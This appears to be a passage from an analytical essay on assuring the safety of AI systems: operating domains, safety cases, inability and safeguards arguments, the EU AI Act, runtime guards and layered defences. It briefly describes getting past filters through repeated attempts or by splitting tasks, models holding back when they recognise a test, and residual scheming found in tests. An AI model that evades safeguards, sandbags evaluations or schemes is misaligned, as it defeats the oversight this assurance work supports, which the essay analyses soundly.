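According to Dobbe, anything that controls a process needs a goal that includes safety constraints, a way to affect the process, a way to observe its state, and a model of how it works. The open assistant lacks a good way to observe, because its developer rarely finds out whether a user followed the advice or what happened next. The hospital, by contrast, can record every correction its doctors make and ask family doctors to report errors that the hospital missed.

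Many difficulties remain within the narrower domain. The abbreviation "MS" can mean multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis (a narrowed heart valve) or morphine sulphate. Bloomfield and Rushby think that giving a model a text to work on leaves it little opportunity to invent material, but that it may still misinterpret the text. They also report that Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition system, has added phrases nobody spoke, which can produce an incorrect list of drugs in medical records.

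The hospital also cannot rely on its official procedures to describe the domain. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from intensive care. The standard procedure requires a written prescription before a nurse gives a drug, but in an emergency a doctor may tell the nurse to give it and the prescription may be written later. An AI system that required the prescription first could delay urgent treatment. Similarly, a summariser that took its list of medicines only from written prescriptions could miss a drug the patient had already received.

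One objection to Khlaaf is that an open assistant is itself a use, with a record that its developer can study. The developer could sort past conversations by subject, estimate the error rate for each and give priority to the most dangerous subjects. If 3% of 100 million daily conversations concern health and 1 in 100,000 of those contains dangerous advice, 30 people a day receive it. More can therefore be known about an open assistant than Khlaaf's argument suggests. But the developer gets this information only after release, and the questions people ask may change from month to month.

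### Small domains and outside checks

Bloomfield and Rushby agree with Khlaaf that nobody can provide assurance for a general-purpose model without knowing its application, but they suggest ways to make a system built on such a model safer.

One suggestion for self-driving cars is to divide the operating domain into very small ones, called micro-ODDs, each with a simple backup that engineers can verify by conventional means. In heavy traffic, for example, the backup might be a forward radar with emergency braking. On a motorway, it might be a longer-range camera system without AI that reduces speed. A detector recognises which small domain the car is in and selects the matching backup. These backups raise fewer false alarms and intervene less abruptly than a single backup designed for all roads.

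The idea of micro-ODDs carries over to the hospital quite well, though Bloomfield and Rushby do not apply it to language models. An ordinary program could compare every drug and dose in the summary with the prescription record, and another could check the allergies. Neither program could check the diagnosis, where meaning matters more than matching words, so the hospital might copy that field directly from the letter. In an open assistant, the small domains would be much harder to recognise, and most would have no simple backup.

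For applications built on language models, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend checks outside the model. Developers often build safeguards into the model, but these rely on the same interpretation of the input as the model's answer. If the model misreads the abbreviation "MS", its internal safeguard will probably misread it too. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want developers to provide a way for customers to connect their own checks.

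They also doubt that better models will remove the need for this, and use an example from Koopman to explain why. Two systems each fail about once in a million demands. The first has 100 serious faults, each of which causes a failure once in 100 million demands. The second has 100,000, each of which causes a failure once in 100 billion. After a billion demands, testers will have seen practically every fault in the first system but only about 1% of those in the second. Correcting the faults they had seen would almost eliminate failures in the first system but reduce them by only about 1% in the second.

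An open assistant probably resembles the second system, because people keep asking it new things. Limiting a system to a narrow use helps because many of its faults affect only requests it will then never receive.

### Joining the model's case to the hospital's

The evidence is split between the developer, which knows how it trained and tested the model, and the hospital, which knows its patients and staff. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025) calls work on the model "upstream" and work on its applications "downstream". It proposes that developers tell their customers how and why a model can deviate from what people intended. For the summariser, the developer might list dropped items, miscopied numbers and a tendency to overlook the middle of long documents. The hospital could start its own hazard analysis from that list.

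The BIG argument, from the University of York, provides a structure for combining the two kinds of evidence. Its name stands for "balanced, integrated and grounded": it weighs safety against other concerns such as privacy, connects technical evidence with social evidence, and builds on established safety practice. It consists of four linked arguments:

- The ethical argument covers who benefits from the system, who bears its risks and whether this is fair.
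- The system argument covers hazards in the place of use, and what happens when the system leaves its operating domain.
- The argument for a purpose-specific model covers its data, training and tests for that task.
- The argument for a general-purpose model covers dangerous abilities and the controls on them.

An example from Habli and colleagues shows the benefit of tracing a hazard from the ward back to the training. A model learned to recommend doses of a drug that raises blood pressure in patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sudden dose changes can seriously harm these patients. Doctors had made large changes in 3% of 2,160 cases, but the model recommended them in 35%. The researchers retrained the model with a penalty for large changes and with information about the change in dose. The model's rate fell to 8%, still more than twice the doctors' rate.

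A hospital could not do this with a model it rents from another company, because it cannot change how that company trains the model. In *What's Your Context*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025) address engineers in this position who want to build closed general-purpose models into safety-critical systems. Starting from the BIG argument, they appraise existing safety methods for such models and restate the open problems. They warn that the development of these models can be too complex for established, context-specific methods. The hospital has to rely on outside checks, limits on input and whatever evidence the developer agrees to share.

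The BIG argument is a sensible way to organise evidence, but it does not produce any. If the developer provides nothing about how the model was trained, that part of the structure stays empty, though the hospital can at least see what is missing. Habli and colleagues call for case studies on actual AI systems and acknowledge that there is little robust evidence that safety cases are effective, even in traditional industries.

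### Arguing that the model is incapable of harm

Frontier developers have an answer to Khlaaf that requires no list of uses. If a model cannot do something, it cannot do it in any application. This is called an inability argument, and for a biological weapon it might go as follows:

1. Name the harm, such as helping a person without training to make a known biological weapon.
2. Work out what the model would have to do, for instance correct the person's mistakes in the laboratory.
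3. Test whether it can, using the best prompts, tools and extra training that an attacker might have.
4. If it falls well short, conclude that it cannot cause this harm in any use.

The logic is sound, and it exposes a gap in Khlaaf's argument. If a model cannot cause a hazard in any application, the likelihood of that hazard does not depend on the application. An inability argument also holds if someone steals the model or removes its safeguards, provided they cannot add the missing ability.

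The argument covers only the harms that somebody has named, though. A model that cannot help anyone make a weapon may still leave a blood thinner out of a discharge summary. Habli and colleagues add that a claim about a dangerous ability always rests on an assumption about society, in this case that there is a hostile person with access to materials and equipment. The argument therefore still depends partly on context, but assessors can examine a short list of attackers more easily than a long list of uses.

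The third step is the weakest because testers who fail to draw out an ability may have used poor prompts, and a model that recognises a test might hold back. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins and colleagues criticise a published template in which evidence directly supports the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack. They argue that a safety case should explain why the evidence justifies the claim. That explanation would have to cover how hard the testers tried and why a determined attacker would do no better.

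Inability arguments also expire as models improve. To use invented numbers, suppose that a dangerous task requires a score of 100 on some test, the current model scores 40, and scores double every six months. A new model will reach 100 after

6 × log₂(100/40) ≈ 7.9 months

If a model has less than half the necessary ability, its developer therefore has about eight months to prepare another argument. The time may be shorter, because better tools can raise the score of a model already in use.

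### Arguing from safeguards

Once a model has a dangerous ability, the developer has to argue that something prevents people from using it. Habli and colleagues describe a scheme by Clymer and colleagues that orders safety arguments by the model's capability. As capability increases, the arguments rely on things that are harder to measure. Developers first argue that the model is incapable of causing a catastrophe, then that controls would prevent one, then that the model can be trusted, and finally that credible AI advisers consider it safe.

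Safeguards include training a model to refuse harmful requests, filters on its input and output, and the closing of suspicious accounts. The share of harmful requests that these block is a poor measure of protection, because attackers can try again. Suppose a filter stops 99.9% of harmful requests, and each attempt has an independent chance of getting through. The probability that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is

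1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If the developer closes the account after 20 blocked attempts, the probability falls to about 2%, though an attacker may open new accounts. A good safeguards argument should therefore estimate how much time, skill and money an attacker would need. It should also state the consequences of being wrong, because a success rate of 2% may be tolerable for insults but not for biological weapons.

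Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which a training method reduced the rate of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. They treat the remaining scheming as a residual risk that someone in the company would have to accept explicitly. The rate comes from tests, so it could differ in real use, and even 0.5% would mean 5,000 cases in a million similar situations.

Bloomfield and Rushby note that training a model further for a particular purpose can also damage its existing safeguards by accident. If the hospital trained the model on its own letters to improve the summaries, it could no longer assume that the developer's test results applied.

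Inability and safeguards arguments can support claims about a few extreme harms across all uses. They therefore refute the strongest reading of Khlaaf's conclusion, that nothing useful can be said about a model's safety before its use is known. But they provide hardly any evidence about the ordinary errors that would matter most in the hospital, so each safety-critical use still needs a separate assessment.

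### How the EU AI Act divides the work

The European Union's AI Act regulates both AI models and their uses. Its rules for a particular system centre on the intended purpose, which is the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, advertising and technical documents, including the context and conditions of use. An intended purpose resembles an ODD, but the Act does not require it to be as precise. It largely determines whether a system counts as high-risk. Providers of high-risk systems must manage the risks of the intended purpose and of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning other uses that people can be expected to attempt.

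If a company sells the discharge summariser to guide treatment, the summariser may count as a medical device that needs outside assessment, and the Act would then treat it as high-risk. The company would have to consider foreseeable misuse, such as doctors sending summaries without reading them or using the system for children. A customer who gives a general-purpose system a new, high-risk purpose can also take on the provider's duties. This puts responsibility on the party that knows how the system will be used, as Khlaaf recommends, but that party may lack the information it needs about the model.

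The Act therefore requires providers of general-purpose models to document their models and give information to companies that build on them. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate the models, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) points out that the strong safety requirements apply only to models with systemic risk and to high-risk systems. Some general-purpose systems fall into neither group because their providers leave their use open. An open assistant advertised for no medical purpose may avoid the high-risk rules even though its provider knows that people will ask it about their symptoms. The duty to consider foreseeable misuse does not cover such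 an assistant either, because it applies only to high-risk systems. The rules on systemic risk could cover some of these cases, since they include foreseeable large-scale harm to public health.

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Under the Act's original timetable, the rules for most high-risk uses were to apply from August 2026, and those for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

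### Do filters enforce a domain?

Developers could reply that their models have a domain, because usage policies prohibit some uses and filters block them. A policy alone is like the Autopilot manual, which stated a limit that the software did not enforce. A filter adds a way to detect prohibited uses and respond to them.

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use in June 2026, its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. This is comparable to slowing the shuttle in heavy rain instead of stopping it. Dangerous requests are presumably rare, so most flagged requests may be harmless, like most of the shuttle detector's alarms. Refusing every flagged request would annoy many legitimate users, whereas a weaker model can still answer most of these requests adequately.

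Rerouting protects people only if the filter recognises dangerous requests and the weaker model is incapable of the harm in question. The second condition rests on an inability argument, which needs a new check whenever the developer replaces the weaker model with a better one.

The filter also has to classify the intended use from the text of a request. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a request to rewrite a passage, which could come from someone writing in a second language or from a plagiarist. A request to find flaws in a program could likewise come from its owner or from a thief. An attacker can also split a dangerous task into parts that look harmless. The shuttle's rain gauge avoids this problem because it measures a condition that no one is trying to hide.

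Even a perfect filter would exclude only the harmful uses that its designers had thought of, and would leave every other use inside the domain whether or not anyone had assessed it. Similarly, an ODD that let a car drive anywhere except on three named roads could be enforced, but it would not be evidence that the car was safe on every other road.

The hospital can instead block everything it has not specifically permitted. Ordinary software can accept only typed letters from the adult wards, reject any longer than four pages and prevent users from sending the model their own messages. A strange sentence inside a letter could still confuse the model, but users could not give it unrelated tasks, such as planning a wedding or attacking a computer network.

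## What can be claimed when a requirement is missing

The hospital in the last example could state a domain, list the main failures and ask someone other than the developer to check the results. For many AI systems, at least one of these steps is missing. Their developers can still make some claims about safety, but each missing step limits what they can claim.

### A failure rate without a domain

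As earlier examples showed, a failure rate means little unless the domain and the mix of inputs within it are specified. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a consultancy's report for the UK nuclear regulator, adds that even the gradual ageing of a sensor can shift that mix.

Without a domain, the developer can still make a claim about further runs chosen in the same way as the tests. If an agent completed 300 test runs without a failure, such runs should fail at most about 1% of the time. Testers who sorted the runs into categories can also limit the failure rate for any mix of those categories, because it cannot exceed the rate in the worst one. The park shuttle's 300 clean trips included only 6 in rain. If nobody knows how often it will rain, the shuttle's makers can claim only that at most 39% of trips will fail, which is the limit for rain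 alone.

Developers usually respond by narrowing the use until they can describe it, as the hospital did. Otherwise they can estimate a rate from past use, which has the drawbacks described for the open assistant.

### A risk estimate without a full list of failures

Engineers can add up the risks of the hazards on their list, but if the list is incomplete, the total is too low by an unknown amount. Suppose the listed hazards account for 0.001 deaths a year. One missing hazard that kills ten people once a century would add 0.1 deaths a year, a hundred times as much.

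The engineers can still claim that the risk from the listed hazards is below some figure, as long as they do not present that figure as the residual risk of the whole system.

The usual remedy is to limit the harm any failure could do. Adelard's examples are a valve that physically cannot open beyond a certain flow rate and a robot in an enclosed area where it cannot cause a hazard. Engineers then need to show only that every possible output is safe, without working out which outputs are mistakes. But a random number generator connected to the same valve would be safe too, so they must also show that the AI is worth using.

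### A claim that only the developer has checked

If nobody outside the company has checked a safety claim, outsiders have only the developer's word for it. How much this is worth depends on how likely the developer would be to say the same thing about an unsafe system. To use invented numbers, suppose outsiders think there is an 80% chance that a system is safe. The developer would announce that it is safe 99% of the time if it were, and 80% of the time if it were not. After the announcement, the chance that it is safe rises only to

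0.8 × 0.99 / (0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.8) ≈ 83%

An independent checker who passes 95% of safe systems and 20% of unsafe ones would raise it to 95%.

Outsiders can therefore claim only that the developer reports certain results, plus anything they can confirm themselves. A machine-checked proof is an exception, because anyone can run the checker. For most evidence about AI models, companies respond by publishing more of it or by admitting outside evaluators on limited terms. This can change what outsiders can claim, as it did when METR read the examples that Anthropic had left out of its public report. According to the law firm Trowers & Hamlins, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but considered their effect uncertain, partly because outsiders had reviewed so little.

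### A simple guard around a complex component

For machines that move, engineers can often manage without a list of the ways a learned component fails. They put a simple component they can verify in charge of a complex one they cannot. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described this approach in a 2001 paper, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Its appeal, according to Crenshaw (2008), is that the system keeps the safety of the simple algorithm and gains the features of the complex one.

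In this design, known as the Simplex architecture, a complex controller normally runs the machine, a simple verified controller stands by, and a decision program switches to the simple controller when the machine gets too close to danger. Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. Its normal flight software is sophisticated, but its second controller uses control rules that had been in service on the Boeing 747 for over 25 years. The normal software should keep the aircraft within the range of flight that the older rules can handle.

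The complex component can also be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes an F-16 student pilot who passed out during a hard turn over Arizona in May 2016. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. ASTM standard F3269 covers guards of this type in aircraft.

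### The switching rule in numbers

A guard has to act before something goes wrong, so Hobbs and colleagues distinguish states that break no rule yet from states in which the machine can still avoid breaking one. A car 60 centimetres from a wall and driving towards it at 160 km/h has not hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash.

For the park shuttle, suppose a learned controller chooses the speed and a guard checks it every T seconds. The shuttle is d metres from an obstacle and travelling at v metres per second. It can speed up by at most A and brake by at least b, both in metres per second squared. The guard lets the learned controller continue if

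d ≥ vT + ½AT² + (v + AT)²/(2b)

The first two terms are the furthest the shuttle can travel before the next check, and the last is the distance it then needs to stop. If the condition fails, the guard applies the brakes.

With v = 5 m/s (18 km/h), T = 0.1 s, A = 1 m/s² and b = 2 m/s², the limit is 0.505 + 6.503, or about 7 metres. Suppose the obstacle is just beyond that and the learned controller accelerates as hard as it can. At the next check, a tenth of a second later, the shuttle is travelling at 5.1 metres per second with 6.5 metres left, which is just enough to stop. The guard then brakes, and the shuttle does not hit the obstacle, whatever the learned controller commands.

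Engineers can therefore retrain the learned controller without proving the guard correct again. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller, even with a guard.

The guarantee, like the earlier proof about the shuttle's brakes, depends on the assumed braking. If wet leaves halve that braking, a guard that still uses the 7-metre limit would let the shuttle hit the obstacle at about 13 km/h. The rule also treats the obstacle as stationary. A pedestrian walking towards the shuttle at 1.5 metres per second covers another 4 metres before the shuttle stops, so the limit should be 11 metres. The guard must also detect the pedestrian. If it relies on the same camera and network as the learned controller, one error can make both fail.

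Sha also requires that faults in the complex part cannot corrupt the guard and that the guard always runs in time. Engineers normally verify the simple controller in advance as well, but *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace this. In one of its case studies, neural networks provably kept groups of F-16s from colliding, despite sometimes giving unsafe commands.

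Simplex remains in use because completely verifying realistic learned systems is still too difficult. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) adopts it as the safeguard during operation for this reason.

### Why guards suit motion better than advice

The shuttle's guard works because it can measure distance and speed, predict the next tenth of a second from simple physics, and fall back on a safe action. Some machines cannot safely stop, but an aeroplane can circle instead, and a spacecraft can enter a safe orbit.

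Advice has no comparable measurement. The hospital has a safe fallback, which is to send the letter without a summary, but no formula can detect when a diagnosis is close to being dangerously wrong. The harm happens later, when a family doctor reads the summary and acts on it. For an open assistant, even the fallback is doubtful, since refusing to answer could hurt someone asking about chest pain. Adelard explains the underlying difficulty by pointing out that if a conventional program could work out the right answer for every input, engineers would use it instead of the AI.

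Some answers, however, are much easier to check than to produce. Sha's example is sorting a list. An unverified program may rearrange the items in any order, but verified code prevents it from adding, changing or deleting any, then checks in a single pass that the list is sorted. If the result is wrong or late, a slow, verified program sorts the list instead. The same reasoning applies to the hospital's check of doses against the prescription record, and to machine-checked proofs.

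*GURU* (2026) extends the pattern to a hierarchy of AI agents for engineering work. Learned agents propose an answer, a set of rules accepts or rejects it, and a verified solver or collision-avoidance algorithm provides the fallback. This is plausible for engineering calculations, which conventional programs can already do. For an agent with broad freedom to act, Adelard doubts that anyone could identify every possible sequence of actions, let alone the safe ones. If no one can, a monitor could respond only once the system had reached an unsafe state.

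### Layers that fail together

When no single guard is good enough, engineers use several layers of protection. If each of two layers misses 1% of dangerous cases and their failures are independent, both miss only 0.01% of those cases (0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001).

Now suppose a tenth of each layer's failures have a cause that defeats both, such as an input that neither was built to handle. If p is each layer's failure probability and β the shared fraction, both fail with a probability of about

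βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, this is 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 0.11%, which is eleven times the estimate for independent layers. Adding a third layer with the same weakness would lower it only to 0.10%. Keeping two layers but reducing the shared fraction, β, to 0.01 would lower it to 0.02%, so engineers gain more from making two layers different than from adding a third of the same kind.

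*GURU* cites findings from the nuclear industry's experience that digital control systems fail together mainly because identical copies share a software fault, and that the established defence is to use different designs. This is harder to achieve with language models, because different models often make the same mistakes.

People often call such protections "guardrails". The University of York's *New white paper* (2024) suggests that this idea may be too simple, and looks to safety engineering for more specific ways to control the risks of general-purpose AI. The arithmetic above supports this. To work out what a filter contributes, engineers need to know which hazard it addresses, how often it fails and which of its failures it shares with other layers, none of which the word "guardrail" specifies.

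Layers can also do different jobs instead of backing each other up. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes three layers for agents built on language models. In its example, a caregiver asks a robot to visit three rooms, bring water if needed and not disturb anyone during rest periods. Before the robot moves, one layer rejects any plan that breaks the instructions or the rules. Another checks the surroundings and blocks one of the rooms because a medical procedure is under way. While the robot moves, a third stops it for people in the corridor and limits the force of its arm.

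None of these layers can do another's job, so all three must work. Bensalem and colleagues give illustrative probabilities of 0.95 for the first, 0.94 for the second if the first has worked, and 0.96 for the third if both have. The robot then completes a task safely with probability

0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96 ≈ 0.857

This means that something goes wrong in about one task in seven. Strengthening one layer cannot make up for a weak one elsewhere.

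Shared failures have the opposite effect here. Without assuming that earlier checks help later ones, Bensalem and colleagues put the three layers' separate success rates at 95%, 90% and 92%. If the layers never failed on the same task, the robot would be safe in 77% of tasks. If their failures overlapped as much as possible, it would be safe in 90%, because the other two layers would fail only on tasks where the weakest layer also failed. Engineers therefore have to establish whether layers back each other up before they can tell how shared failures affect overall safety.

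Bensalem and colleagues argue that three layers are necessary because the relevant information arrives at different times. The instructions are available before the robot acts, the state of the room only when its sensors observe it, and the motion only as it happens. This is a good argument for checking at all three stages, but it is less relevant to a chatbot that only answers questions, since it has no movement or physical surroundings to monitor. They also recommend deriving the motion limits from a physical model that shares nothing with the language model, which would help more than using a different language model for each layer.

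### Starting small and limiting authority

Developers can also manage with incomplete evidence by releasing a system in stages. The first users provide evidence, and if the system is worse than expected, it harms fewer people than it would have in a full release.

The rule for failure-free tests gives some guidance on how fast to expand. After n uses without a failure, the 95% limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. If the developer then allows k times as many uses, the record is consistent with up to about

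(3/n) × kn = 3k

failures in the next stage. Doubling the number of uses risks up to 6 failures, and a tenfold expansion up to 30. Thirty clumsy sentences may be acceptable, but thirty missed drug allergies are not, so the safe pace depends on how bad a failure would be.

Adelard suggests that nuclear operators begin with uses that have no safety function. More critical uses could start with what it calls "human-in-command", where the AI acts only on request and only on specified tasks. These steps reduce the danger, but evidence from an easy task may not apply to a harder one. For example, a model that sorts maintenance records well might still misjudge an alarm.

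Staged release can also harm different people from those it benefits. The company and its later customers benefit from the evidence, while the first patients, or the pedestrians in the first city with driverless taxis, are harmed by the early failures. Coldicutt, Anyamele and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Safety Paradox*, reviewed 333 sources on AI in engineered systems and found that the people who benefit from AI are often not the people it harms. The hospital can avoid much of this problem by letting the model write summaries that nobody uses for treatment. This exposes no patients, but it also provides no evidence about how family doctors would react to the summaries.

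Limits on authority restrict what a system may do rather than how many people use it. Sha mentions a pump that lets patients give themselves morphine after surgery. Nobody can verify the patient's judgment, so the pump has to be safe however often the patient presses the button. Similarly, a company could let an AI agent place up to 100 orders a day, worth at most £50 each. The orders then cannot cost more than £5,000 a day, whatever mistakes the agent makes.

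A limit like this holds even if nobody has listed the possible failures, but it covers only the type of harm it measures. The agent could stay within budget and still order something dangerous. Companies often require human approval for such cases, which shifts some of the burden to the approvers. If an agent requests 200 approvals a day and each takes a minute to review, someone spends more than three hours on them and will probably start approving without reading. That person may also get the blame for a mistake they miss.

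### Khlaaf and West on lowered thresholds

None of these measures settles how much risk is acceptable or who should decide. Khlaaf and West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI companies have taken over this decision. They accuse the companies and some AI safety organisations of "safety revisionism", which means using the vocabulary of safety engineering while lowering its standards, especially for military uses.

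Khlaaf and West take their standard of comparison from nuclear power. Chauncey Starr, a former Manhattan Project engineer who helped found the analysis of technological risk during the Cold War, thought that in a democracy engineers should estimate risks and society should decide which to accept. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit equal to the risks of everyday life, about 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year, or 100 per million people. Khlaaf and West quote the proposed design target, which was far stricter, as 10⁻⁸, although the figure beside it, 0.1 deaths per million, equals 10⁻⁷.

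The upper limit was not especially cautious, since the 5,000 annual deaths on German roads that Ladkin mentioned, about 6 × 10⁻⁵ per person, fall within it. But anyone could read the number, dispute it and compare a reactor with it. Khlaaf and West find no equivalent for AI. Companies promise, for example, that models will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", without defining the term or giving a probability.

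They object to the use of several terms:

- A safety case should show that a system meets a threshold derived from an earlier decision about acceptable risk. Google DeepMind's framework instead refers to a target that is "set based on a safety case".
- Red-teaming in computer security is a staged attack that tests whether an organisation can detect and respond to a real one. In AI, it usually means prompting a model to produce harmful output, with no particular use in mind.
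- Military testing asks whether a system can do a specific job safely. General benchmarks of a model's abilities do not answer this.

Khlaaf and West cite reports that an algorithm used by the Israeli military estimated how many civilians were in an area by counting mobile phones. It did not account for phones that were switched off or for children without phones. This is a failure of validation, because the algorithm could count every active phone correctly and still underestimate the number of people.

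The criticism of the terms is largely convincing, because a company that chooses its own target and also argues that it has met that target can always succeed. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) likewise finds that new safety practices for advanced AI are often inconsistent with established risk management and may undermine it. Khlaaf and West also criticise Habli and colleagues for giving no concrete thresholds in their BIG argument, which tries to bring the two kinds of practice closer together.

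The claim that thresholds have fallen is stronger for military uses than for consumer chatbots. Armed forces already had safety standards, so replacing those with general benchmarks lowers the threshold, whereas consumer chatbots had no earlier threshold. Khlaaf and West also dismiss existential risks from AI as speculative, which fits poorly with their nuclear example, because nuclear engineers analyse hazards even when they have never caused an accident.

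### The case for acting on partial evidence

Khlaaf and West want elected bodies, courts and the public to decide what risks are acceptable for AI, and acknowledge that this could take years or decades. Critics can object that such a delay also harms people. Adelard allows for this argument in principle. Operators of nuclear sites must reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, and an AI component that could cause a hazard may still be justified if it prevents greater hazards.

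The hospital can put numbers on the choice. Suppose its doctors now write the summaries themselves and make a serious error in 1 of every 500, or 40 a year among 20,000 letters. The hospital expects that the model, with a doctor checking its work, would halve this to 20. But there is some chance q that the true rate would be 1 in 100, or 200 a year. Using the model at once would then either prevent 20 errors a year or add 160. On average, it does more good than harm only if

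160q < 20(1 − q)

which means that q must be below one in nine. If the hospital puts q at 20%, it should not switch all its letters to the model yet.

It could instead try the model on 500 letters, with an expert checking every summary before it goes out. The chance of finding no serious errors is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, if the model is as bad as feared, and about 61% if it is as good as hoped. A clean trial would reduce q from 20% to about 0.3% and take roughly 42 hours of expert time. This is a good argument for limited use on partial evidence, and it weakens the case for waiting until every requirement is met.

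The calculation assumes that existing human practice is the fair comparison. This seems reasonable for a task that people already do, because the patients will get a summary either way. Khlaaf and West reject the comparison for safety-critical systems, arguing that AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do. They add that nobody could compare a nuclear reactor with a person doing the same job.

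Their objection shows that an average error rate leaves out how many errors happen at once, though the human error rate is still relevant. A tired doctor who misreads "MS" endangers a few patients, and a colleague may notice. If a hundred hospitals use the same model and an update makes it drop allergies from its summaries, all of them start making the same mistake on the same day. A trial in one hospital before the update would not detect this. The hospitals could reduce the danger by installing each update in a few hospitals first, and by keeping the conventional program that checks allergies against the patient's record.
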